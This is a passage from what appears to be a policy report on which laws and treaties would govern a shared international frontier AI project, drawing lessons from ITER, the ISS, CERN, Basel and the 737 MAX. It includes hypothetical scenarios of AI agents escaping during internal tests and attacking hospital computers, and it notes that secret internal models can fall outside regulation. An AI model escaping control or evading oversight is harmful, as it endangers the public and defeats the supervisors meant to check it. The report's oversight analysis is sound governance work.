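Companies may hesitate to report early if they fear bad publicity or a fine. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The Commission holds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the firm cautions that nobody yet knows whether this will hold up in practice.

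### Three candidate standards

Partners could build a common standard from what everyone requires, from what most require, or from the strictest version of each duty.

No duty in the main table is legally binding in all six columns, because neither Britain nor the federal schemes impose any of them. If promises also count, all six provide for some assessment of dangerous capabilities, including hacking. A standard limited to such assessments would not specify what the partners should do when they found a danger.

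The other two candidates contain much more. In the table below, "most" means at least four of the six columns, and in practice those four are the EU and the three states.

| Duty | What most require | Strictest version |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, or designation |
| Framework | A written framework that the developer follows | Publication, plus an unredacted copy for the regulator |
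| Risk assessment | Weapons, cyberattack and loss of control | The same, plus manipulation and other systemic risks |
| Outside testing | Disclosure of outsiders' part in the tests | Independent tests and a yearly compliance audit |
| Security of model weights | Written security practices | Defence against insiders and a skilled ten-person team with €1 million |
| Incident deadline | 15 days after a death or serious injury | 24 hours for imminent danger to life, 2 days for irreversible infrastructure disruption, 72 hours for other critical incidents, 5 days for a serious breach without injury |
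| Internal use | Some assessment before release | Tests during training and summaries every three months |
| Whistleblowers | No common duty | Legal protection and an anonymous channel with monthly updates |
| Power to halt | None | Restrict, withdraw or recall |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The majority in the middle column depends on counting three American states separately. The same content is law in four of the six columns. But the partners in a shared project would be governments, and of the EU, the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Canada, only the EU and South Korea have binding safety rules for frontier developers at the level of government that would sign the founding agreement.

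From 2028, a large company that has signed the Code and operates in Europe and all three states will already face nearly every requirement of the strictest standard, shown in the right-hand column, because the state laws apply on top of a company's other legal duties. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws together as a de facto national compliance standard. The new step for the partners would be to apply these duties to a project that may have no sales or revenue.

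Promises can still be useful, especially where a government has no time to legislate. CSIS gives the example of Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit Mythos to vetted organisations, which was consistent with the Seoul commitments. But no authority could have compelled that decision, and another company might have released the model. Assessment is the one duty common to all six columns, yet CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

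### Why one certificate would not be enough

Companies often use technical standards to avoid proving the same thing to every regulator. An independent auditor checks the company against a standard and issues a certificate, which other countries can accept. For frontier AI, one obstacle is that the standards define risk differently.

ISO 31000, the general standard on risk from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are those of the organisation using the standard, and the effect can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. European standards written for the Act must use that definition, so they start from the people who might be hurt.

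Under ISO's definition, Heron's developer could record the invented hospital attack as a threat to its reputation and weigh it against expected sales. Under the Act's definition, sales do not reduce the risk, because only the harm and its probability count. The American state laws would treat the attack as a catastrophic risk only if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, because the developer's highest damage estimate, €200 million, is well below their $1 billion threshold.

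ISO's standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, narrows the gap by requiring organisations to consider effects on individuals and society. But a certificate under it covers how a company manages AI and does not establish that a particular model is safe. Under the state laws, developers have to explain how they use international standards, so a certificate could support their frameworks. It would not prove to the Commission that Heron's systemic risks were acceptable.

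The new European standards will not solve this soon. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists seven main drafts, including prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18286 on quality management. As of April 2026, only the quality management draft had completed its public enquiry, and the standards bodies aimed to finish in the last quarter of the year. The drafts mainly support the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. General-purpose models come under a different chapter, so even the finished standards could not be used to certify Heron.

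A shared project could work around the disagreement by recording the probability, the likely number of people hurt and the financial damage for every scenario. Each regulator could then apply its own definition of risk to the same data.

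## Which laws would reach a shared project

Whether the AI Act would apply to a shared project depends mainly on whether the project supplies its model to anyone in the EU. Under *Article 2*, the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, so a government laboratory can have the same duties as a company.

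A developer places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Freshfields lists the Commission's examples, which include online access, an app and a copy on a customer's own computers. A laboratory in Texas that installed its model on a French ministry's servers might therefore be placing it on the EU market, even if it had never offered the model for sale.

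It is unclear whether a shared project's supply of AI to governments would count as "commercial activity". *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) draws on the Commission's guide to EU product rules, under which even a non-profit organisation can act commercially. Whether it does depends partly on how regularly it supplies the product and what it intends. One delivery to a founding government might not count, but regular access for ministries in several EU states probably would.

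The partners would also need to know which of them has the legal duties. According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, the coordinator of a consortium may be the provider, depending on the case.

### What the Act exempts

Four exemptions in *Article 2* could matter to a shared project. Some cover only AI systems, while others also cover models. A system is a model plus the software and tools that let people use it. Nannini and colleagues stress that the Act regulates models and systems separately. The duties for frontier developers apply to the model.

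| Exemption | Covers systems | Covers models | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military, defence and national security | Yes | Not mentioned | Only for exclusive use |
| Scientific research and development | Yes | Yes | It must be the sole purpose |
| Research, testing and development before release | Yes | Yes | Ends with release or first use; excludes tests in real-world conditions |
| Police and judicial cooperation by foreign authorities and international organisations | Yes | Not mentioned | Needs adequate safeguards for fundamental rights |

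Suppose a project's model is used only to plan drone flights for several defence ministries. The drone system is exempt, but the text does not mention the model inside it. A strict reader could conclude that a developer who supplies the model to those ministries still has all the frontier duties.

The EU AI Act's exemption for defence and national security probably covers models as well as systems. *Article 2* also leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, whatever body they entrust with the work. *Recital 24*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains that public international law is a more appropriate framework for defence, and that reason applies equally to models. But no EU court appears to have ruled on the point, and the European Commission's summary of the exemption in *Scope and objectives* also mentions only systems.

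The word "exclusively" limits the exemption further. If one partner's tax office started using the drone planner to schedule inspections, the Act would apply to that use. The exemption would therefore not cover all the work of a project serving both defence and civilian ministries.

A court might also narrow the exemption. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exemption contradicts earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. For example, a system that defends a power grid might face both foreign spies and ordinary criminals.

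The research exemption looks more promising for a laboratory such as EFAI, because it explicitly covers models. But the developer must build and use the model only for scientific research. EFAI's founders hope to create companies from its results, so EFAI would find it difficult to claim that its models are only for research.

The Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products, but does not define scientific research. Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines it as research done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product research, under that regulation, includes scaling up a production process. By analogy, he would treat an experiment on a deliberately flawed model as scientific research, and work to make training chips run more efficiently as product research.

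Pistillo acknowledges that scale is an imperfect test, since CERN's Large Hadron Collider is enormous but purely scientific. Purpose is an imperfect test too, because a discovery made out of curiosity can end up in a commercial model. Even so, a project that aims to train ever more capable general-purpose models would have a weak claim to the exemption.

The exemption for work before release affects when the AI Office learns of a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must notify the office of models with systemic risk "to be placed on the EU market", so the duty seems to depend on the developer's plans. If partners started training a model in March 2027 for their own use and decided in January 2028 to sell it in Europe, the AI Office might first learn of it ten months after training began.

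The Act exempts international organisations only when they use AI systems to cooperate with the EU or its members on law enforcement and judicial matters. The exemption refers to organisations "falling within the scope of this Regulation", so the drafters evidently assumed that the Act could apply to them. Being founded by treaty between several states would not by itself exempt an organisation that trained a frontier model.

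*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended other parts of *Article 2* in July 2026 but left these four exemptions and the definition of placing on the market unchanged.

### A model that only its developer uses

Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. A shared project might only ever use a model internally, for example to write code, analyse intelligence or design the next model. Lawyers disagree about whether such use can count as placing the model on the market.

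The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count internal use of a model as placing it on the EU market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

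The guidelines follow Recital 97, part of the explanatory preamble to the Act. As Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, the recital exempts developers from the model duties when they use their own models for "purely internal processes" that meet neither condition. But according to the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This could bring every frontier model under the Act, including a secret one. It could also mean only that once such a model is on the market, its developer cannot use the exceptions open to makers of weaker models. The narrower reading fits the binding articles better, since a recital can help to interpret them but cannot override them.

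Pistillo proposes another route to covering internal use, in four steps:

1. To make a model useful, the developer connects it to tools, data and computers, and so builds an AI system.
2. Staff in the EU start using that system. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use in the Union".
3. Recital 97 treats a developer's model as placed on the market once the developer has built it into its own system and put that system into service.
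4. The model duties therefore apply, even though no customer has ever used the model.

He adds that the alternative would be strange, because the Act would then cover a company's internal use of fairly simple systems but exempt its internal use of the most powerful general-purpose models.

There are good objections to this argument. Article 2 refers to putting systems into service but, for models, only to placing them on the market, and Pistillo's reading would remove most of that difference. The third step also depends on a sentence in a recital, and the next sentence excludes purely internal processes. Pistillo himself calls the question open.

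The readings would lead to different results for a project whose staff work in an EU state:

| Internal use of a frontier model | The Commission's reading | Pistillo's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents for staff | Probably outside the Act | Covered |
| Screening job applicants | Covered, because it affects their rights | Covered |
| Designing a new model for sale | Probably covered, if essential to the product | Covered |
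| Designing a new model that will also stay secret | Probably outside the Act | Probably covered, as product research |

The fourth use may be the most dangerous, because a hidden model could help to build an even more capable one, but under the Commission's interpretation the Act would probably not cover it. If all the project's staff and computers were in Texas, it would be hard to describe their work as use in the Union under any interpretation. The Act does cover foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, but that rule applies to systems and would not by itself impose the duties for frontier models on the developer.

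### American state laws and the federal government

The state frontier laws come closest to covering a model that isn't sold, because they also apply to internal use. But the Supreme Court has long held that the supremacy clause, the part of the US Constitution behind preemption, also bars states from regulating the federal government's own operations without the consent of Congress.

In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the US Supreme Court ruled that Maryland could not punish a post office driver for carrying the mail without a state driving licence. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), it held that Kentucky could not make federal sites obtain state air pollution permits, because Congress had not clearly authorised this. By the same rule, California could not require a federal laboratory to publish a safety framework or submit quarterly risk summaries unless Congress clearly authorised it.

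The US government owns most Department of Energy laboratories, but universities or companies run them. The Supreme Court considered this arrangement in *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), after a worker was injured at a federal nuclear plant in Ohio that a private company operated. The Court said that states cannot directly regulate such a plant, even when a contractor does the federal work, unless Congress clearly allows it. Congress had clearly done so here, so Ohio could award the worker extra compensation for a breach of its safety rules.

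A company that trains a model in its own data centre under a federal contract has much less protection from state law. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Court let the state impose reporting and labelling rules on firms that sold alcohol to military bases. The main opinion held that a state law is invalid only if it regulates the federal government directly or discriminates against it or those it deals with. The frontier laws apply to large developers whether or not they work for the government, so they should pass that test.

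States face two limits when they regulate federal contractors. A state may not single out these contractors for heavier burdens. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a Washington compensation law for workers at the Hanford nuclear site on this ground. A state also may not give itself a veto over the federal government's choice of contractor. In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), the Court overturned a builder's conviction for working on an air force base without a state licence. A state could probably require a federal contractor to report an AI incident, but not to obtain a state licence before training a model for the government.

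California's SB 53 also has two exceptions for federal work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Less of the law would therefore apply to more secret work. For example, if a federal contract forbade a company to disclose that a model existed, California could not require the company to publish a summary of that model's risks.

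Who owns the data centres could therefore decide whether state law applies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies could concentrate frontier training in facilities with extensive security controls. State regulators would probably have no say over what happened inside those facilities if the federal government owned them, but most of the state duties would apply if the companies did. The federal government's immunity from state law would not help allied governments that wanted outside supervision of the project.

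### What general law applies in Britain

A UK-hosted project would have no frontier AI law to obey, but more general laws would still apply. Data protection law would apply if it trained on personal data, workplace safety law would protect its staff, and a hospital harmed by the project's carelessness could sue for negligence. None of these laws requires anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

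The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes hacking a crime, but it was written for people who mean to break in. If an AI agent escaped from a test against its operators' wishes, a prosecutor might find it hard to prove that anyone had the necessary intent. The Act would be more useful against a criminal who stole the model and used it.

If the project were part of the British government, some general laws might not apply to it. British courts presume that an Act of Parliament does not bind the Crown, which here means the government, unless the Act says so or clearly implies it. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court applied this presumption in holding that the ban on smoking in enclosed public places and workplaces did not bind the Crown in state-run prisons. Parliament would therefore have to make clear that any future frontier AI law covered government laboratories.

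Even a law that binds the Crown may be difficult to enforce against it. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 gives government departments most of the duties of other employers but does not allow anyone to prosecute the Crown for breaking them. Under data protection law, a minister can certify that national security requires an exemption. A project run through a separate company would probably have less protection from these laws than one inside a ministry.

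### How a treaty can change the answer

An international organisation usually gets its legal position from two documents. The founding treaty sets out its powers and its members' obligations, and a headquarters agreement with the host state settles which local laws and officials it must accept.

These documents can provide immunity from enforcement, exemption from the law itself, or both. A diplomat, for example, must obey the speed limit, but the host state cannot prosecute them for breaking it. An organisation with the same kind of immunity would have to follow the host's safety law, but unless it waived its immunity, inspectors could not enter its data centre and courts could not fine it.

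Under the UN's 1947 headquarters agreement with the United States, American federal, state and local law generally applies at the headquarters in New York. But the UN can make its own regulations where its work requires them, and these override any inconsistent American law there. A frontier AI project with the same power could set safety rules stricter or weaker than its host country's.

An international organisation can also agree to follow the host country's law in a particular field, as ITER, the international fusion project in France, did for nuclear safety. For AI, a headquarters agreement could give the host's regulator access to the computers and test records while keeping the organisation immune from unrelated lawsuits.

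Immunity may also depend on what the organisation does. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that American law gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can generally sue over commercial activities. An organisation based in the United States that sold access to its model might therefore face lawsuits that one doing only internal research would avoid, unless its founding treaty granted broader immunity.

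An EU member state that hosted the project also could not use a new treaty to exempt it from an EU regulation such as the AI Act, because EU law takes precedence over the later commitments of individual members. If France hosted a project from 2028, the EU would have to join the agreement or change the Act to exempt the project. This would give the EU influence over any organisation that settled on its territory, but it might also encourage partners who disliked the Act to choose another host.

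Most of these questions would not arise for EFAI. Its founders plan to set it up as a non-profit company, and state ownership alone does not give a company legal immunity.

### Four projects, kept secret or sold

Suppose each of four projects trains a model in 2028 with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to exceed both the European and American thresholds. Everyone who works on a model is in the project's host country. A Californian company with more than $500 million in revenue leads the American consortium. "Internal" means that only the project's staff use the model, and "sold" means that European companies can buy access to it.

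In the last column, "settled" means a legal text or a leading court ruling gives a clear answer, and "contested" means both sides have serious arguments. "Inference" marks a conclusion drawn from the texts that no court or regulator appears to have tested.

| Project and use | Binding rules relevant to frontier safety | Enforcer | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal laboratory, internal | The federal government's own orders and contracts | The agency in charge | Settled that state laws need Congress's consent; inference that the AI Act does not apply |
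| US federal laboratory, sold in the EU | The same, plus the AI Act | The agency; European Commission | Settled that the Act covers foreign public bodies; inference that a fine would be hard to collect |
| US company consortium, internal | State frontier laws, except where a federal contract overrides them; export controls | State attorneys general; US Commerce Department | Settled that state laws cover companies; contested how far export law covers access to models |
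| US company consortium, sold in the EU | The same, plus the AI Act | The same, plus the Commission | Settled, though which partner is the provider depends on the case |
| International organisation in an EU state, internal | Possibly the AI Act; host laws that its agreement accepts | Commission and host authorities, if immunity allows | Contested whether internal use counts; inference on enforcement |
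| International organisation in an EU state, sold in the EU | AI Act; host laws that its agreement accepts | Commission and host authorities, if immunity allows | Settled that it has no general exemption; inference on enforcement |
| UK-hosted project, internal | No frontier law; general law only | Ordinary regulators, police and courts | Settled on British law; inference that the AI Act does not apply |
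| UK-hosted project, sold in the EU | General British law, plus the AI Act | British authorities; Commission | Settled that the Act covers foreign providers |

The AI Act would apply to any of the four projects that sold a model in the EU, whoever ran it. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before it starts selling, according to the European Commission. If the Commission could not collect a fine from a foreign government, it could still try to restrict the model's sale.

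If the model stays internal, no outside frontier regulator oversees the federal laboratory or the UK-hosted project. The company consortium is the best supervised of the four because the states require regular reports on internal use, but a federal secrecy clause could remove much of that supervision. The international organisation's position would depend on an unresolved question of EU law and on the immunity its founders gave it.

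The law thus gives partners who dislike supervision a reason to keep their model off the European market, however dangerous it is. Government ownership can weaken supervision further, even if it reassures the public, because the partners would then be checking their own work.

Suppose agents from the UK-hosted project escape during an internal test and disable computers at a hospital in Lyon. French police could investigate the attack, and the hospital could seek compensation, although state immunity might be an obstacle if the project belonged to the British government. But the project would probably have had no duty under any frontier AI law to test the agents beforehand or report the escape to the AI Office.

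The partners would have to write those duties into the founding agreement. The duties should begin when training begins, because a secret model may never be released. They should also cover models for defence. The agreement would need to name an inspector and grant them access to the data centre, so that the project could not use its immunity to refuse a safety check.

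## How earlier international projects set and enforced safety rules

The founders of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, agreed in 2006 that the project would have to follow French safety law and give French inspectors access. The founders were China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear energy community. They are a more divided group than the allies who might build a frontier model. The partners in the International Space Station and at CERN made different choices. Banking and aviation have no shared project, but their regulators have spent decades aligning national rules.

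### ITER and the French nuclear regulator

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) reproduces ITER's founding agreement. Article 14 requires the organisation to observe the host state's law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, workplace safety, licensing and the environment. ITER's immunities do not reduce this duty. Any decision on Article 14 matters needs Euratom's consent, and any amendment needs ratification by all seven members, so the other six could not outvote Euratom to loosen radiation limits.

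France authorised the reactor in 2012. A year later its nuclear regulator, then called ASN and now ASNR, set several hold points, which are stages of construction that ITER may not begin without the regulator's approval. The third hold point covers assembly of the tokamak, the ring-shaped machine that will confine the hot fuel. ITER applied for approval to start assembly in February 2021, and ASN had a year to decide.

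ASN refused a week before the deadline. The letter, ASN's *Iter INB no 174* (2022), lists faults in the design, the calculations and the parts:

- ITER expected more neutron radiation than the maximum in its design.
- Its radiation maps did not show that it could keep workers' exposure under control.
- The shielding was unfinished, and its weight would affect the structure that holds up the tokamak.
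- The model of the building left out recent changes in weight, and places where the concrete base had come away from its earthquake bearings.
- The first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber around the fuel, had the wrong dimensions, so the planned welding might not work.

ASN asked for a complete new file based on a final design and warned ITER against making hard-to-reverse changes to the faulty sections.

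ITER's head of safety described the refusal as a normal part of licensing a first-of-a-kind machine. In *The next step in ITER licensing*, Perrier (2022) wrote that it had not affected the schedule and that ITER hoped to supply the key answers by the middle of the year. He said the hold point stopped ITER from welding the first two sections together, which is irreversible, but not from preparing them. ITER lowered the first section into the assembly pit in May 2022.

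By the end of 2022, ITER had announced that the vessel sections needed repairs and that the vessel's heat shields had corrosion damage. ASN reported that its inspections that year had found a lack of safety culture in the handling of some manufacturing defects. According to ASN, ITER took the first section back out of the pit in 2023.

ITER had planned to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in December 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reports that under ITER's June 2024 plan, fusion experiments with deuterium, a form of hydrogen, will begin in 2035. The regulator's refusal is at most one cause of the delay. Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER's fresh delays* (2022) also cites the defects themselves, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine.

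The hold point was still in force after the old schedule had been dropped. In its report on 2025, ASNR wrote that ITER still needed authorisation to assemble the vessel and planned to apply in 2026, four years after the refusal. Meanwhile, ITER has continued with work that it can undo. By mid-2026 it had placed six of the vessel's nine sections in the pit, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures*. ITER also proposes to prove the reactor's safety one phase at a time, because it had difficulty making a conclusive case for the project's whole life.

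On 14 April 2026 the regulator exempted ITER's vacuum vessel from French and European rules on pressure equipment. ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026) explains that those rules came from ordinary nuclear reactors, where pressure puts the most strain on the vessel, whereas in ITER electromagnetic forces do. The technical reason is sound, and the vessel is still subject to nuclear safety oversight, though outsiders might be suspicious because the members welcomed the savings in time and money.

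ITER's common rule was therefore much stricter than the weakest standard available. Britain, for comparison, regulates fusion machines like other uses of radioactive materials outside the nuclear industry, according to Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026). The partners probably accepted French law because they could not have the site without it. France had good reason to insist, since an accident would first harm people living nearby. Accepting French law also gave the partners a regulator that already had inspectors and legal powers.

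Britain has no comparable AI law that could apply to a frontier project, but partners could use hold points whichever country hosts it. They could require an inspector's approval before a training run starts, before agents get internet access and before a copy of the model leaves the building.

### The space station and its exceptions

Several countries' laws apply aboard the International Space Station. The Parliament of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces the 1998 agreement between Canada, Japan, Russia, the United States and a group of European governments. Under the agreement, each partner keeps jurisdiction over the modules it registers and over its own nationals on board. The US space agency, NASA, sets the overall safety requirements, and the other partners write detailed ones for the parts they supply.

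Under NASA's memorandum with the Russian Space Agency (NASA, 1998), each space station partner uses its own safety requirements, which must "meet or exceed" the overall ones. The overall requirements are therefore a common minimum. Each partner certifies its own modules, and NASA certifies the station as a whole. If an emergency in orbit leaves no time for agreement, NASA decides.

The station's common requirements faced their first big test before anyone lived on board. Russia was building Zvezda, the module that would provide living quarters, life support and guidance, and had already built Zarya, which NASA paid for. In *Space Station* (2000), the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, compared both modules with those requirements.

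| Subject | Common requirement | Russian-built modules in March 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Space debris | At most a 2.4% chance of a puncture in 15 years | 25% for Zvezda with its existing shields |
| Loss of cabin pressure | Equipment keeps working | Much of the equipment would eventually fail |
| Windows | Certified to last 15 years | Zvezda's designed to last 5 |
| Noise, averaged over a day | 55 decibels | 62 to 64 in Zarya after repairs; 70 to 75 expected in Zvezda |

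NASA had already relaxed the noise limit to 60 decibels for Russian-built modules because Russian officials would not agree to 55, but the modules exceeded that limit too. GAO cites a study of 50 cosmonauts from Mir, the earlier Russian station on which Zvezda's design was based. Virtually all had suffered temporary hearing damage, and for some the damage was permanent and ended their flying careers.

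A partner could fail to meet a requirement only with written permission. NASA's safety panel, which included representatives of the other partners, reviewed each case and approved it if there was a plan to reduce the risk or the fault would last only a limited time. For debris, NASA accepted a 5% chance of a puncture in the first 3.7 years, after which astronauts would fit better shields. The chance over the remaining 11.3 years would then be 3.8%. The combined chance over the full 15 years was about 8.6%, more than three times the limit.

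NASA cleared Zvezda for launch in July 2000 and promised to resolve the problems in orbit. Furniss reported that the first crews would install noise mufflers and wear earplugs. NASA officials blamed the faults on a shortage of Russian money, the reuse of old designs and disagreements between engineers. NASA probably cleared the module partly because it had no ready substitute, so a refusal would have stopped the whole project.

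The written rule was stricter than the weakest partner wanted, but exceptions brought the standard applied in practice much closer to what that partner could meet. A government that supplied most of a frontier project's chips could expect similar exceptions. Even so, the procedure was better than a weak common rule because it recorded each fault, the reason for accepting it and the deadline for fixing it, which Congress's auditors could then check.

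An air leak in Zvezda has since tested the division of authority as well. Cracks in the tunnel between the module and one of its docking ports have leaked air since 2019. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) called the cracks and leaks a top safety risk and reported that the leak had reached its highest rate in April 2024. That November, NASA and the Russian agency, now called Roscosmos, still disagreed about the cause and the danger. SpaceNews reported that NASA feared a "catastrophic failure" of part of the module.

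In June 2026 Roscosmos found that the leak had grown to two pounds of air a day, and decided to cut away a bracket to reach a suspected crack. NASA said the method could have increased the risk to the surrounding structure. It ordered five crew members, including one Russian, to shelter in a docked spacecraft they could escape in. Roscosmos said the crew was in no danger, according to CNN's *NASA directs its ISS crew members to board spacecraft amid leak repair*. Roscosmos called off the cutting later that morning to take more measurements.

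According to NASA, Roscosmos decided both to start the repair and to pause it. NASA could protect people from its partner's module but did not take control of it. In October, Antena 3's *Rusia nu a reușit nici după 7 ani să repare scurgerea* repeated reports that Roscosmos would permanently close off the tunnel, possibly under pressure from NASA. Neither agency had confirmed this.

A frontier project could be divided in the same way, with each partner responsible for its own data centre. If one partner's centre let an agent escape, the others could disconnect from it, as NASA moved its crew. But they could not make the partner switch the agent off unless the founding agreement gave someone that power.

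### CERN's agreement with two hosts

CERN's site crosses the border between France and Switzerland, so relying on national law would have meant choosing one country's law or applying different laws in different parts of the same tunnel. In a 2010 agreement, CERN and the two states chose "best practice" in radiation protection and safety as the standard, taking into account both countries' laws, European directives and international recommendations. CERN applies the standard under the joint oversight of the French and Swiss authorities.

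The wording binds CERN less tightly than Article 14 binds ITER, which must observe French law rather than just take it into account. But it does not let CERN follow the more lenient host's rules. Both hosts already had strong radiation rules, so a high common standard was easy to accept.

CERN's most serious recent accident happened in September 2008, before this agreement, when a faulty electrical connection in the Large Hadron Collider released tonnes of helium and damaged dozens of magnets. Nobody was in the tunnel. CERN investigated and kept the machine off for more than a year, but the collider could not have run anyway. An inspector's order to stop a machine that was working well would be a better test of enforcement, but there seems to be no public record of one at CERN.

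Chatham House notes that each CERN member state has one vote and that the council normally decides by simple majority, so no single government can dominate it. This arrangement would appeal to small partners in a frontier AI project, but the United States, which would hold a majority of the votes in Forethought's plan, would probably find it unacceptable.

### Basel: a minimum that states adopt in their own time

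Banks lend mostly other people's money. Their capital, which belongs to the owners, absorbs the first losses when borrowers fail to pay. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from leading economies, agreed that international banks should have capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

Risk weights make safer assets count for less. Under the original rules, a bank might have $100 million in business loans at a weight of 100%, $100 million in home loans at 50% and $100 million in US government bonds at zero. Its risk-weighted assets would be $150 million, and it would need 8% of that, or $12 million, in capital. Any country could demand more. In 2010, when the committee's new rules came to 10.5% with a safety buffer, a Swiss commission proposed 19% for the country's two largest banks.

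The 8% minimum was higher than the weakest partner's level. Japanese banks had little capital by this measure, but they wanted to do business in London and New York. In January 1987 the American and British authorities published a joint proposal on capital, and other countries had to consider what would happen if the two applied it to foreign banks. Japan accepted the 8% minimum but won a concession on the definition of capital. Its banks could count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shares, so ¥100 billion in paper profits became ¥45 billion in capital. Much of that capital disappeared when the Tokyo stock market collapsed in the 1990s.

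Banks continued to measure risk differently after they were allowed to estimate some risks with their own models. In 2013 the committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same borrowers. Their results differed enough to move a 10% capital ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction. The same number can therefore represent different levels of safety, as METR's three estimates for a single AI model also showed.

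The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision cannot enforce its rules. Each member has to write them into national law, and since 2012 teams from other countries have checked the result. In December 2014 they graded the United States "largely compliant" and the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. One of the main reasons for the EU's grade was that it had exempted banks' derivatives with many companies, pension funds and governments from a capital charge. Some countries, including Switzerland, corrected their rules during their reviews, but the EU kept its exemption.

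Adoption has also been slow. The committee finished its latest package in December 2017 and wanted it in force by January 2022, then allowed another year because of the pandemic. The EU applied most of it from January 2025 but postponed the part on trading risks to 2027, partly because American regulators had not finalised their version. Britain chose to start in January 2027. American regulators published a proposal in July 2023, announced major changes after fierce opposition from banks, and still had no final rule at the end of 2025.

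Some countries apply the Basel rules to fewer banks than others. In 2019 American regulators freed most banks with less than $250 billion in assets from the full requirement to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a 30-day crisis. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in a run in March 2023. The Federal Reserve later estimated that the bank would have been about 9% short of the full requirement in December 2022. The exemption did not formally break the Basel agreement, which covers only internationally active banks.

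Basel's record suggests that partners can agree on strict rules but may be slow to apply them. Allies who copied the model for frontier AI might wait seven years or more for the last partner to adopt the rules. They could avoid much of this delay by allowing only partners that apply the rules to use the project's computers.

### The 737 MAX and borrowed certificates

An aircraft maker would lose years if every country certified each new design from scratch. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relies on much of the work of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when it approves an American aircraft, and the FAA does the same for European ones. Such mutual recognition works best when, as here, both sides have very similar written requirements and experienced regulators.

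Both agencies approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

In October 2019 a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported that the FAA had not properly understood the flight-control software MCAS when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, so Europe, by relying on the FAA, had relied on the manufacturer too. The quality of the checking had fallen to the weakest partner's level, even though the written standard had not.

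EASA suspended Boeing 737 MAX flights on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes itself, and it reviewed other parts of the flight controls as well as MCAS. Its pilots flew their own tests in September 2020. The FAA cleared the aircraft that November, but EASA waited another ten weeks and added conditions. It allowed pilots to switch off a false stall warning that might distract them, and it barred airlines from using the MAX for certain precision landings. Boeing also agreed to develop a further safeguard against bad sensor readings.

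Europe kept mutual recognition. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told members of the European Parliament in 2021 that the agency would do more independent reviews of American projects. It still accepts much of the FAA's work because repeating all of it would take far more staff. Airbus also needs the FAA's approval to sell its aircraft in the United States, so neither side would gain from ending the agreement.

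Partners who recognised each other's AI tests would face the same danger of relying on a check that the other partner had not done itself. If CAISI accepted the results of hacking tests run by Heron's developer, and AISI and the Commission then accepted CAISI's findings, all three would appear to have tested a model that only its developer had examined. Each partner would need to know who had run every test. It would also need the right to repeat a test and to suspend its own use of the model without waiting for the others, as EASA did.

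### How far the comparison holds

These five cases can show that a strict common rule is possible, but not how often partners who try for one succeed. ITER, the station, CERN and the satellite organisation Intelsat are well known partly because their partners got as far as building something, while projects that broke up over safety rules before anyone signed are much harder to find.

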